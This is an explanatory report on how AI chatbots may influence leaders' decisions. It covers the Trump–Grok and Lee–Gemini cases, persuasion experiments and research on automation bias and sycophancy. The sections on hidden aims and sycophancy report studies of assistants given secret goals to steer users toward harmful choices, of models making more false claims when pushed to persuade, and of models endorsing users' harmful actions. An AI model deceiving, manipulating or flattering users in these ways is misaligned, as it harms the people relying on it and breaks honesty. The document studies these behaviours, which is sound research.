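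Officials told TIME that Trump "came away thinking Grok was ingenious". This is evidence of influence by the broad definition, because it describes an effect on what he believed about Grok. Its value as evidence about the raid depends on when he formed that opinion. If he was impressed in December, he may have given the prediction more weight when he decided. Retellings differ on the timing. Truthout presents his admiration as a reaction to the answer, while El Diario de Sonora's *Demócratas investigarán a Trump por usar la IA Grok de Elon Musk* (2026) places it after the operation. If he was impressed only after the crowds had celebrated, his admiration can't have contributed to the raid, though it could make him more likely to believe Grok next time.

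Musk's presence makes it even harder to isolate Grok's effect. He may have suggested questions or commented on the answers, and Trump might have been as impressed by Musk as by the software. Musk's company can also change how Grok answers, so the letter treats the chatbot as a possible channel for its owner's views.

TIME's account contains no evidence of manipulation. The prediction appears to have been right, at least about the celebrations. But an accurate answer to a narrow question can still leave a leader badly informed. Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said the raid killed more than 100 people, which a forecast about celebrations doesn't cover. If the conversation misled Trump, the problem may have been his question rather than the answer.

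### The dispute over the records

The chat logs would show what Trump asked and what Grok answered, and Raskin and Garcia tried to secure them. In a letter dated October 28, 2026, they asked Trump whether he had really been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties. They told him to preserve every prompt that he and his staff had submitted to chatbots in official work, along with the answers, and named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They argued that these exchanges belong to the United States under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which covers material that a president and his staff create or receive in the course of their duties.

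They also asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on November 11. IBTimes UK counts ten topics, including limits on entering classified information, outside companies' access to the logs and Trump's use of chatbots around people like Musk. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) describes the demand as part of an inquiry into whether Grok has influenced White House policy.

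A White House official told the news site Nextgov that the administration "preserves all required records in accordance with the law". The official did not say whether the conversation took place or which records the administration considers "required". In April the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, had declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, and that opinion is being challenged in federal court. The congressmen's view that the Act covers chatbot exchanges is also a legal argument, not a court ruling.

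Raskin and Garcia could not compel the White House to brief them because they were in the minority. Their party won the House on November 3, so Garcia will be able to issue subpoenas when he takes over the Oversight Committee in January 2027. The White House counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia in a letter dated November 9 that the Democrats' investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality", as Texas Public Radio's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026) reports.

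No public report shows that the briefing took place. Later that month Garcia told 13 of Trump's allies and relatives to preserve their records, but the four subjects he named did not include chatbots. Raskin's next round of letters was about encrypted messaging apps such as Signal, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest*. A subpoena might still produce the Grok logs in 2027. Investigators could use them to check the official's account of the conversation, but to judge its effect, they would also need evidence of what Trump thought before it.

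### Lee Jae-myung's Gemini post

In the South Korean case, the use of AI is certain because the president announced it himself. Lee's government had created two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Public Prosecution Office. On October 20, 2026, the investigation agency's head sat in on a Cabinet meeting for the first time, which critics said threatened the independence of criminal investigations. The next day Lee replied on X with a post titled "I asked Gemini" that shared an answer from Google's chatbot.

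Segye Ilbo's *李 “제미나이에 물어보니 위헌적 억지”… 중수청장·공소청장 국무회의 배석 불가론 반박* gives the text of Gemini's answer. According to the answer, the objection was unconstitutional sophistry, because the law on government organisation puts the heads of all central administrative agencies under the president's direction and lets the heads of important agencies attend the Cabinet. Lee added in a separate post that the heads of the forest service, the fire agency and the coast guard also attend, and he promised not to direct individual investigations.

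Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, replied with a Gemini response of her own, warning that using the president's supervisory authority to justify the agency heads' attendance could threaten their political neutrality. She accused Lee of asking a biased question to get a biased answer. Her case also shows how an AI's answer can change when someone repeats it. According to OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자"*, the response stated that a president who used his supervisory role to pressure individual investigations might be committing an impeachable abuse. Na left out the condition about pressure and presented attendance itself as grounds for impeachment.

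The dates count against the claim that Gemini led Lee to seat the investigation agency's head in the Cabinet. Lee posted Gemini's answer the day after the disputed meeting. *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐* (박, 2026) reports that his communications secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had given the same reasons publicly at the Cabinet meeting on October 13. Sung had an interest in playing down the AI's part, but anyone can check a claim about a public statement. On the available evidence, Lee used Gemini at the follow-up stage, when he was defending a decision he had already made. He could still have consulted a chatbot earlier without saying so.

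Lee said he already knew the answer when he quoted Gemini. In OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기*, he says he wanted critics to feel how elementary their mistake was. If so, he was using the chatbot to influence the public. An answer from software can look like a neutral ruling even when the person who publishes it chose the question. Sung maintained that Lee had only checked the facts of the law, but in that case Lee could have quoted the law itself.

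### The reversed-question test

Na's accusation suggests a useful test, although her own comparison was too small to prove her right. If a chatbot's answer depends on which way the question leans, asking it both ways should reveal this. One version could be "Isn't it obvious that the agency heads may attend the Cabinet?" and the reverse "Isn't it obvious that the agency heads must stay away?" A neutral version would be "Does the law let the agency heads attend?" Everything else, including the facts supplied, should stay the same.

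Each version of the question needs to be asked more than once, because chatbots generate text partly at random. Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Han quotes, note that identical questions can get different answers. Suppose that Gemini's answers to the neutral question would favor Lee 60% of the time. Two people who each asked it once would then get opposite answers 48% of the time (twice 0.6 × 0.4), even though neither had slanted the question. This could explain why Lee and Na got conflicting answers.

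Suppose a tester asks the chatbot each version 20 times, and it says the agency heads may attend in 17 answers to the favourable wording, 12 to the neutral one and 6 to the hostile one. The gap of 11 between the two slanted versions is too large to blame on chance, though a gap of five or six could be chance. A leader who received one of the 17 favourable answers therefore got an answer that reflected the wording of the question as well as the law. If the counts had been 17, 17 and 16, the tester would have found no sign that the wording mattered.

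The tester should start a new conversation each time, preferably from an account with no history, because earlier chats and information about the user can also change the answer. Choi Eun-seok, a spokesman for Na's party, pointed this out and suggested that a chatbot accustomed to Lee's views might have become "another Lee Jae-myung". Someone who doesn't know which wording produced which answer should sort the answers by a rule fixed in advance, because a tester who expects bias may read it into an ambiguous reply.

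Another opposition politician, Kim Jae-won, came close to running such a test at a party meeting. OhmyNews' *대통령이 썼다고 비난하더니… 국힘 최고위 등장한 '제미나이'* reports that Kim asked Gemini whether the agency heads' attendance wasn't likely to destroy public trust in the fairness of investigations. Gemini answered that the law could be read as allowing attendance, but that attendance might create an impression of interference and called for care. So even a leading question didn't make Gemini contradict Lee's legal point. Kim's answer differed from Lee's mainly in emphasizing what is wise rather than what the law permits.

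Kim then added that Lee was a defendant in criminal trials, and Gemini's answer became much more critical. Kim had supplied a new and relevant fact rather than reversing the question, and a careful human lawyer might also have changed the advice on hearing it. Gemini's sycophancy evidently had limits, because when Kim finally suggested that it should replace Lee as president, it answered that AI could not govern or make responsible judgments.

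A chatbot can pass the reversed-question test and still be wrong, because its training can give it a constant slant that produces the same answer whichever way the question is worded. Asking several systems helps to expose this. In an interview, Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI ethics and governance, recommends trying several independent models for hard or important questions, preferably from different countries. But systems that learned from much of the same text can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. In the same interview, published in full in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she also warns that a chatbot's answer may not have come from the sources it names. The user has to open those sources and check that they support the answer.

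The test also examines only the chatbot. A leader may ignore a badly slanted answer or act on a sound one, so measuring the chatbot's effect on the leader requires a different method.

### Weight of advice

When a decision comes down to a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

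weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose an investment committee values a firm at $400 million, consults an AI system that values it at $520 million, and settles on $490 million. The advice was $120 million above the first estimate and the committee moved up by $90 million, so the weight it gave the advice is 90/120, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the committee didn't move at all, and a weight of 1 means it adopted the AI's figure. The weight is negative if the committee moves away from the advice and above 1 if the committee moves past the AI's figure. When the advice equals the first estimate, the weight is undefined, and when the two are very close, a trivial change in the committee's estimate can produce a huge weight.

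The weight would be 0.75 whether the AI had found a real patent the committee had overlooked or had invented one. The formula measures only how far the committee moved toward the AI's advice. It doesn't account for whether the advice was true, what the AI left out or whether the committee could check its reasoning, so it can't distinguish good advice from manipulation. Telling them apart requires examining the advice itself.

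The AI may not have caused all of the increase. The committee might have raised its estimate because of a second discussion or a rival's bid that afternoon. Suppose comparable committees reconsider the same firm without AI and settle on $430 million on average. Then only $60 million of the $90 million increase is plausibly the AI's effect, and the weight falls to 0.5. The measure is more reliable in experiments than in a single case because one committee has no such comparison group.

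The committee needs to write down its first estimate before it sees the advice. Members who have just settled on $490 million may well remember starting higher than they did. If they recall a first estimate of $460 million, the weight comes out as 30/60, or 0.5, and the AI appears to have mattered much less than it did. Bad memory alone can cause this error, and a committee that wants to look independent has another reason to make it.

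The method also works for some decisions that aren't about money. Before asking a chatbot how likely it is that most people in a country would welcome the capture of their president, a leader could write down his own estimate. If his estimate was 40%, the chatbot's was 80% and he ended at 60%, the weight would be 0.5. Nobody has reported that Trump recorded such an estimate before his conversation with Grok, so the weight can't be calculated in his case.

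If the committee's analysts used the same AI system to prepare the papers, its assessment of the firm may already have influenced the committee's written first estimate of $400 million. The committee could then ignore the AI's advice completely and record a weight of zero, despite having relied on the system for that estimate.

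## What experiments show about persuasion in conversation

Experiments provide a comparison group, which is missing when we look at a single president or investment committee. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people and ask each of them how strongly they agree with a statement, such as "The government should ban petrol cars from city centres", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to talk either with an AI that argues for the statement or with an AI about something unrelated, such as artificial sweeteners. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, including ways nobody measured.

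The chat about sweeteners is the control, which shows how much answers change when nobody tries to persuade the participants. If the first group's average rises from 40 to 53 and the control group's from 40 to 42, the effect is 11 points. That average could mean that everyone moved 11 points, or that one person in five moved 55 points and the rest didn't move.

### AI against champion debaters

Much of the best evidence comes from overlapping teams led by Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The teams recruit participants in similar ways, so a flaw in their shared methods would affect several of the field's main results.

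*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

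The researchers gave the humans a lot of help. They found the best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals by vote, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

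| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. It did slightly better in the experiment with the coached debaters, and the last row uses that higher figure.

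The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but they improved by only about one point, which could easily be chance. Even the best human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

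In typed conversation between strangers, AI is now more persuasive than the best human persuaders tested against it. This partly supports Altman's prediction of superhuman persuasion, although the AI's lead over champions is a modest four or five points. The experiments offer much less support for the claim that an AI could get almost anyone to do almost anything. Of the participants who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. About half of the opponents therefore still did not support it, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds.

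### Volume of information

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI whose replies they shortened to about 55 words and slowed to about 92 seconds. This AI had no lead over the coached debaters.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted AI. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference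 in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

This explanation fits the data well, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the researchers changed the length and speed of the messages without separately varying the number of claims. A long reply that arrives instantly may also leave people less time to think of objections, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one.

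An earlier and larger study supports the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues, which let them compare the possible sources of an AI's persuasiveness.

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
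| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| A scoring system that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.4 |

The gain from facts and evidence is measured against a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques with a good reputation among political campaigners did worse than that instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and the exchange of personal stories.

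The researchers built the scoring system by training a second model on more than 56,000 past conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Groups with little money and no access to the leading companies' best systems can therefore build persuasive AI.

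Tailoring messages to each participant added surprisingly little, despite frequent warnings about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding gains of about 3 points and others finding little or nothing. But the 2025 experiments tailored messages using a participant's age, politics and a short statement of their views. Someone trying to influence a particular minister might have years of speeches and private emails to draw on, and the experiments didn't test tailoring with that much information.

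Pushing the models to give more facts also led them to make more false claims. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

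The false claims appear to be a by-product of the AI's method rather than the reason it persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. But listeners can't count on noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

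### How long the effects last

A month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another study, of 2,190 people, in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later.

In the longest follow-up, most of the persuasive effect had faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from their attitude experiments to answer the questions again, and 2,782 people did, between five and ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The team hadn't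 registered this follow-up in advance, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

The fading matters less when a decision immediately follows the conversation. Someone who signs an order five minutes afterward does so under nearly the full effect, and the order stands even if their opinion later returns to what it was. Little of the effect is left after six months, but all these results come from people who discussed an issue with the AI briefly, usually once. Nobody yet knows whether regular conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

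### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion makes a practical difference only if people act on it. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

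*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports another pair of experiments, in which 14,779 people were asked to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive the organisation's emails. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, it also raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions by about 8 pence.

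The researchers found no evidence that the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. But with so few data points, the results would also fit a true correlation of 0.5, so they don't show that the effects on opinions and actions are unrelated.

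Other results from the same experiments are stronger evidence that changing minds and prompting action require different methods. An AI that supplied facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, but it increased petition signing by 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came when the AI could combine all the methods, including helping people plan when and how they would act. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

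This second finding resembles Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying, in which lobbyists achieve more by helping their allies than by converting their opponents. An AI trying to get a minister to act might do better by encouraging a plan she already liked. She might not notice the influence, since her opinion would not have changed.

### When the AI has a hidden aim

In the experiments described so far, the AI mostly argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested an assistant that pretended to be helpful. Their 233 participants imagined themselves in everyday situations and rated four options for each. Some chose a purchase, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others chose a response to an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. One option was good and three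 were harmful. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and one whose low price hid a costly subscription.

Participants then discussed the options with an assistant built on GPT-4o. One version had instructions to serve the user. Another had a secret target among the harmful options and was told it would earn 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same secret target plus a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

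In the paper's results section, participants in the financial cases switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time with the second assistant and 28.3% with the neutral one, a difference of 33 percentage points. The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a difference of about 27 points. For the emotional cases, both sections give 42.3% and 12.8%. The list of techniques made almost no difference. More than three-quarters of participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial cases, however, 13% of those who used the second assistant and 29% of those who used the third mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

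These effects are partly due to the experiment's design. The products were imaginary and had no brand names, so participants had little information beyond what the assistant told them, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. Even with the neutral assistant, more than a quarter of financial decisions ended up worse than before. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can miss an assistant's hidden aim than of how often such an aim would succeed against someone who knows the subject.

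In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with some real money at stake. The team, from Google DeepMind, tested the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, it had the same goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards slanted in the same direction, so the study measured the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

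The AI added most to persuasion in finance, where participants divided an imaginary sum between two funds and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. It added less on public policy and least on health, possibly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use them and 8.8% when it wasn't. But the model was usually no more successful when it manipulated more often, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind.

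Both studies suggest that searching an AI's answers for manipulative language is a poor way to tell whether it is steering someone. An assistant with a hidden goal can do much of its steering by choosing what to recommend and what to mention. Familiarity with AI may not help people much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which people who knew a lot about AI, or used it often, were just as likely as others to fall for its deception.

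### From an average to one leader

An effect that would transform a mass campaign may do nothing to a particular leader. Suppose, for example, that an organiser asks 1,000 people to sign a petition. Their support follows a bell curve with an average of 40 on the 0–100 scale and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of them are between 20 and 60. Each person signs if their support is above 50. About 31% of them are above 50, so about 310 people sign.

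An AI talks to all of them and raises everyone's support by 10 points. The average rises to 50, so half of them are above the line and 500 people sign. If the petition opens later, when only a third of the shift remains, the average is about 43 and 370 people sign. That is still about 60 more signatures than the organiser would have got without the AI.

Unlike the organiser, someone who wants a particular leader's signature cares who signs. A leader who starts at 45 rises to 55 and signs. One who starts at 20 rises to 30 and doesn't sign, and one who starts at 60 would have signed anyway. The conversation changes the outcome only for the 19% of the group who start between 40 and 50. Once two-thirds of the shift has faded, the conversation changes the outcome only for the 6% who start between about 47 and 50, so the leader who started at 45 no longer signs.

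People don't all move by the same amount, and those who disagree at the start have further to move. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive AI they could build would move people who initially disagreed by an average of 26.5 points. That would take the leader who started at 20 to 46.5, still short of the line. Some leaders would move further than the average, but the petition experiments suggest that even those who crossed the line might not act.

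To judge the risk in a real case, it is therefore more useful to know the leader's prior position and how soon after the conversation she had to decide than to know the average effect of AI. AI is much more likely to sway a close decision that she must make within the hour than a position she has defended for years. However, someone who can try to influence many ministers or many decisions is in the same position as the organiser.

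### What nobody has tested

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, but that evidence of their effectiveness in the real world is limited. The contests with debaters and canvassers have since extended the experimental finding to experts. Real-world evidence is still limited, because those contests were also experiments with paid volunteers.

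Paying participants secures their attention, which is hard to get elsewhere. The report points out that putting a message in front of people often costs more than producing it. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any money, and they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But these participants had chosen to spend their time on surveys, and heads of government or fund managers may not respond the same way. One small clue is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

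The conversations were also short, typed and between strangers. Human persuaders might do better in speech, since nobody can take in 294 spoken words in a second. They might also do better with people who already know and trust them. On the other hand, chats of 7 to 14 minutes reveal little about how persuasive an assistant would be to someone who has consulted it every day for a year.

The stakes in these experiments were a pound or two, a signature or an opinion. Being wrong about a merger or a military operation does far more harm, which gives people a reason to check what they hear. Researchers can't ethically create such stakes, so this gap between the experiments and real decisions will be the hardest to close.

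The easiest limitation to fix is that participants heard only one side, from one partner, before giving their answer. The report lists competing viewpoints as one possible limit on an AI's influence, and a minister or a board normally hears several. Researchers could give each participant a second adviser, human or AI, who argues the opposite case before the final answer. If most of the 13 points then disappeared, a colleague who disagrees might be a leader's best protection against AI persuasion.

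## How powerful people respond to advice and agreement

The participants in most of those experiments were paid volunteers from the general public. Whether the results apply to a prime minister or a fund manager depends on how powerful people differ from others in their thinking and working conditions.

There are good reasons to expect powerful people to be harder to sway. A finance minister has usually heard the main arguments about a tax before, so she would learn less from a chatbot's long list of facts than a study volunteer would. Her staff can check the facts, and her rivals will attack any weak ones in parliament. She also meets many people who want something from her, and has learned to ask what they want.

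There are also reasons to think powerful people are easier to manipulate. A minister with ten minutes for a file can't check much of it. People whose careers depend on her may hesitate to tell her she is wrong. Years of speeches and interviews reveal what she believes, which makes it easier to find an argument she will like. Even her suspicion of lobbyists, whose interests are obvious, may not protect her from an AI assistant that she opened herself and that has no apparent interest in her decision.

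Most of these reasons depend on her circumstances rather than on how she thinks. Her staff can protect her only if she consults them, and her rivals can do so only if they learn what she is planning. A minister who is hard to sway in a cabinet meeting may therefore be much easier to sway when she is alone with a laptop the night before.

### Do elites think differently?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on members of the public and on elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) tests how well his analysis holds up.

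A study of this kind might tell half its participants that the United Nations has approved a military intervention and measure how much this raises their support. If support rises by 10 points among citizens and by 7 among legislators, the gap between the two groups is 3 points. Kertzer compared elites and the public on 162 such effects and found a statistically significant gap in 39, or 24%. About eight would pass the usual test by chance, so he applied a stricter one, which left 19, or about 12%. He concludes in the paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), that political scientists overstate how differently elites and the public make decisions.

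But a study can miss a real gap. Elites are hard to recruit, so many samples were small, and an experiment that moves nobody can't show who is easier to move. Guntermann and Lenz therefore removed 23 effects, such as placebos, that didn't belong in the comparison. They also combined similar effects and looked separately at the ones that had clearly worked.

| Effects compared | Number | Share with a significant gap |
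|---|---|---|
| All those in Kertzer's analysis | 162 | 12% |
| After removing some and combining others | 90 | 23% |
| Only those that clearly moved the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only those that clearly moved elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows probably exaggerate the differences, because selecting effects that clearly moved one group tends to pick out cases where that group happened to move unusually far. Guntermann and Lenz also think the numbers are too small for firm conclusions. Their figures give the size of each gap but not which group moved further, so even if elites do respond differently, we can't tell from these results whether they are harder or easier to sway.

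Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of 5,741 members of the elite with those of 20,479 members of the public, in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two groups' opinions ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Marginal Revolution interprets this line of work as showing that elites argue from the biases of their class and background rather than from expertise. But the correlations show only that the same policies tend to be popular in both groups. Elites could still have better reasons for their opinions, or hold them more firmly.

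None of this research tested advice from AI, but it suggests that it is reasonable to start by assuming high office alone doesn't make a person more resistant to influence. Anyone who claims that a particular leader is resistant should be able to explain what protects that leader.

### Advice from a machine

People can err in two ways when a machine advises them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its output even when there is good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

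*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

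Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. A chief executive who has tried a few chatbots and read some articles about them may well be in that middle group.

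The differences are modest, though. The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and the curve shows only indirectly who relies on AI too much, rather than who relies on it most. People who had done well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often. If the same holds for leaders, those who are very confident in their own judgment may ignore an AI's good advice along with the bad.

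In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers about three-fifths as often as the comparison group. A table in the paper puts the rates at 14% and 23%, while the text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratio is similar either way.

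The cadets also changed more of their answers when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. Members of the public in the comparison group changed their answers about equally often whatever they read about the testing.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the cadets' better judgment. But the cadets were also better at the task, having identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to take anyone's advice. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Sorting aircraft in seconds, as a 22-year-old cadet, is also a very different task from choosing a strategy as a general. Still, the result is some evidence that people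 can learn to match their trust in a machine to its record.

Noticing an AI's mistakes may become harder as the systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. If an assistant answers a minister's routine questions correctly for a year, she has good reason to stop checking its answers, and she may then miss one that is badly wrong.

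### Why assistants agree with their users

Unlike automation bias, which affects how people treat an answer, sycophancy affects the answer itself. It can arise from a common training method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a chatbot's answers, and the developer trains a second program to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people give better ratings to answers that agree with them, the second program will learn to predict higher ratings for those answers, and the chatbot will learn to agree.

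A slight preference among the raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose they compare pairs of equally accurate answers and 60% of the time choose the one that matches their own opinion. The second program gives the agreeable answer a slightly higher score in every pair. A chatbot trained only to maximise this score would give the agreeable answer almost every time. Developers also reward accuracy and other qualities, which can counteract the tendency but may not remove it.

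CounterPunch's *The Sycophancy Machine* (2026), an opinion piece, cites research in which Anthropic analysed the ratings used to train its own models and found that agreement with the rater's beliefs strongly predicted an answer's score. It also cites a 2023 study in which ten language models changed their answers nearly half the time when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Today's models may change their answers less often, but a minister who questions a correct answer could still get a wrong one in its place.

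Companies have reason to limit sycophancy because too much of it makes a product worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the chatbot became excessively flattering. Milder sycophancy is harder to notice because each user sees only their own conversations and tends to find the answers sensible.

A March 2026 study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what their users had done. The models did so 49% more often than humans, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. They sided with the author in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where the forum's members had judged the author to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of 6,560 potentially harmful actions, which included lying and forging signatures.

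The same team tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read about an imaginary conflict, while others discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI, people were up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve the conflict than after one with a less agreeable AI. Giving the AI a neutral tone or telling participants that the answer came from a machine made no difference. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) adds that participants trusted the sycophantic AI more. It also quotes Jurafsky as saying that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

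Leaders also have to decide whether to admit a mistake or back down in a dispute, and more than a friendship is at stake. But these experiments compared a more agreeable AI with a less agreeable one, so they can't show whether a sycophantic assistant is worse than none.

### A sycophantic assistant compared with none

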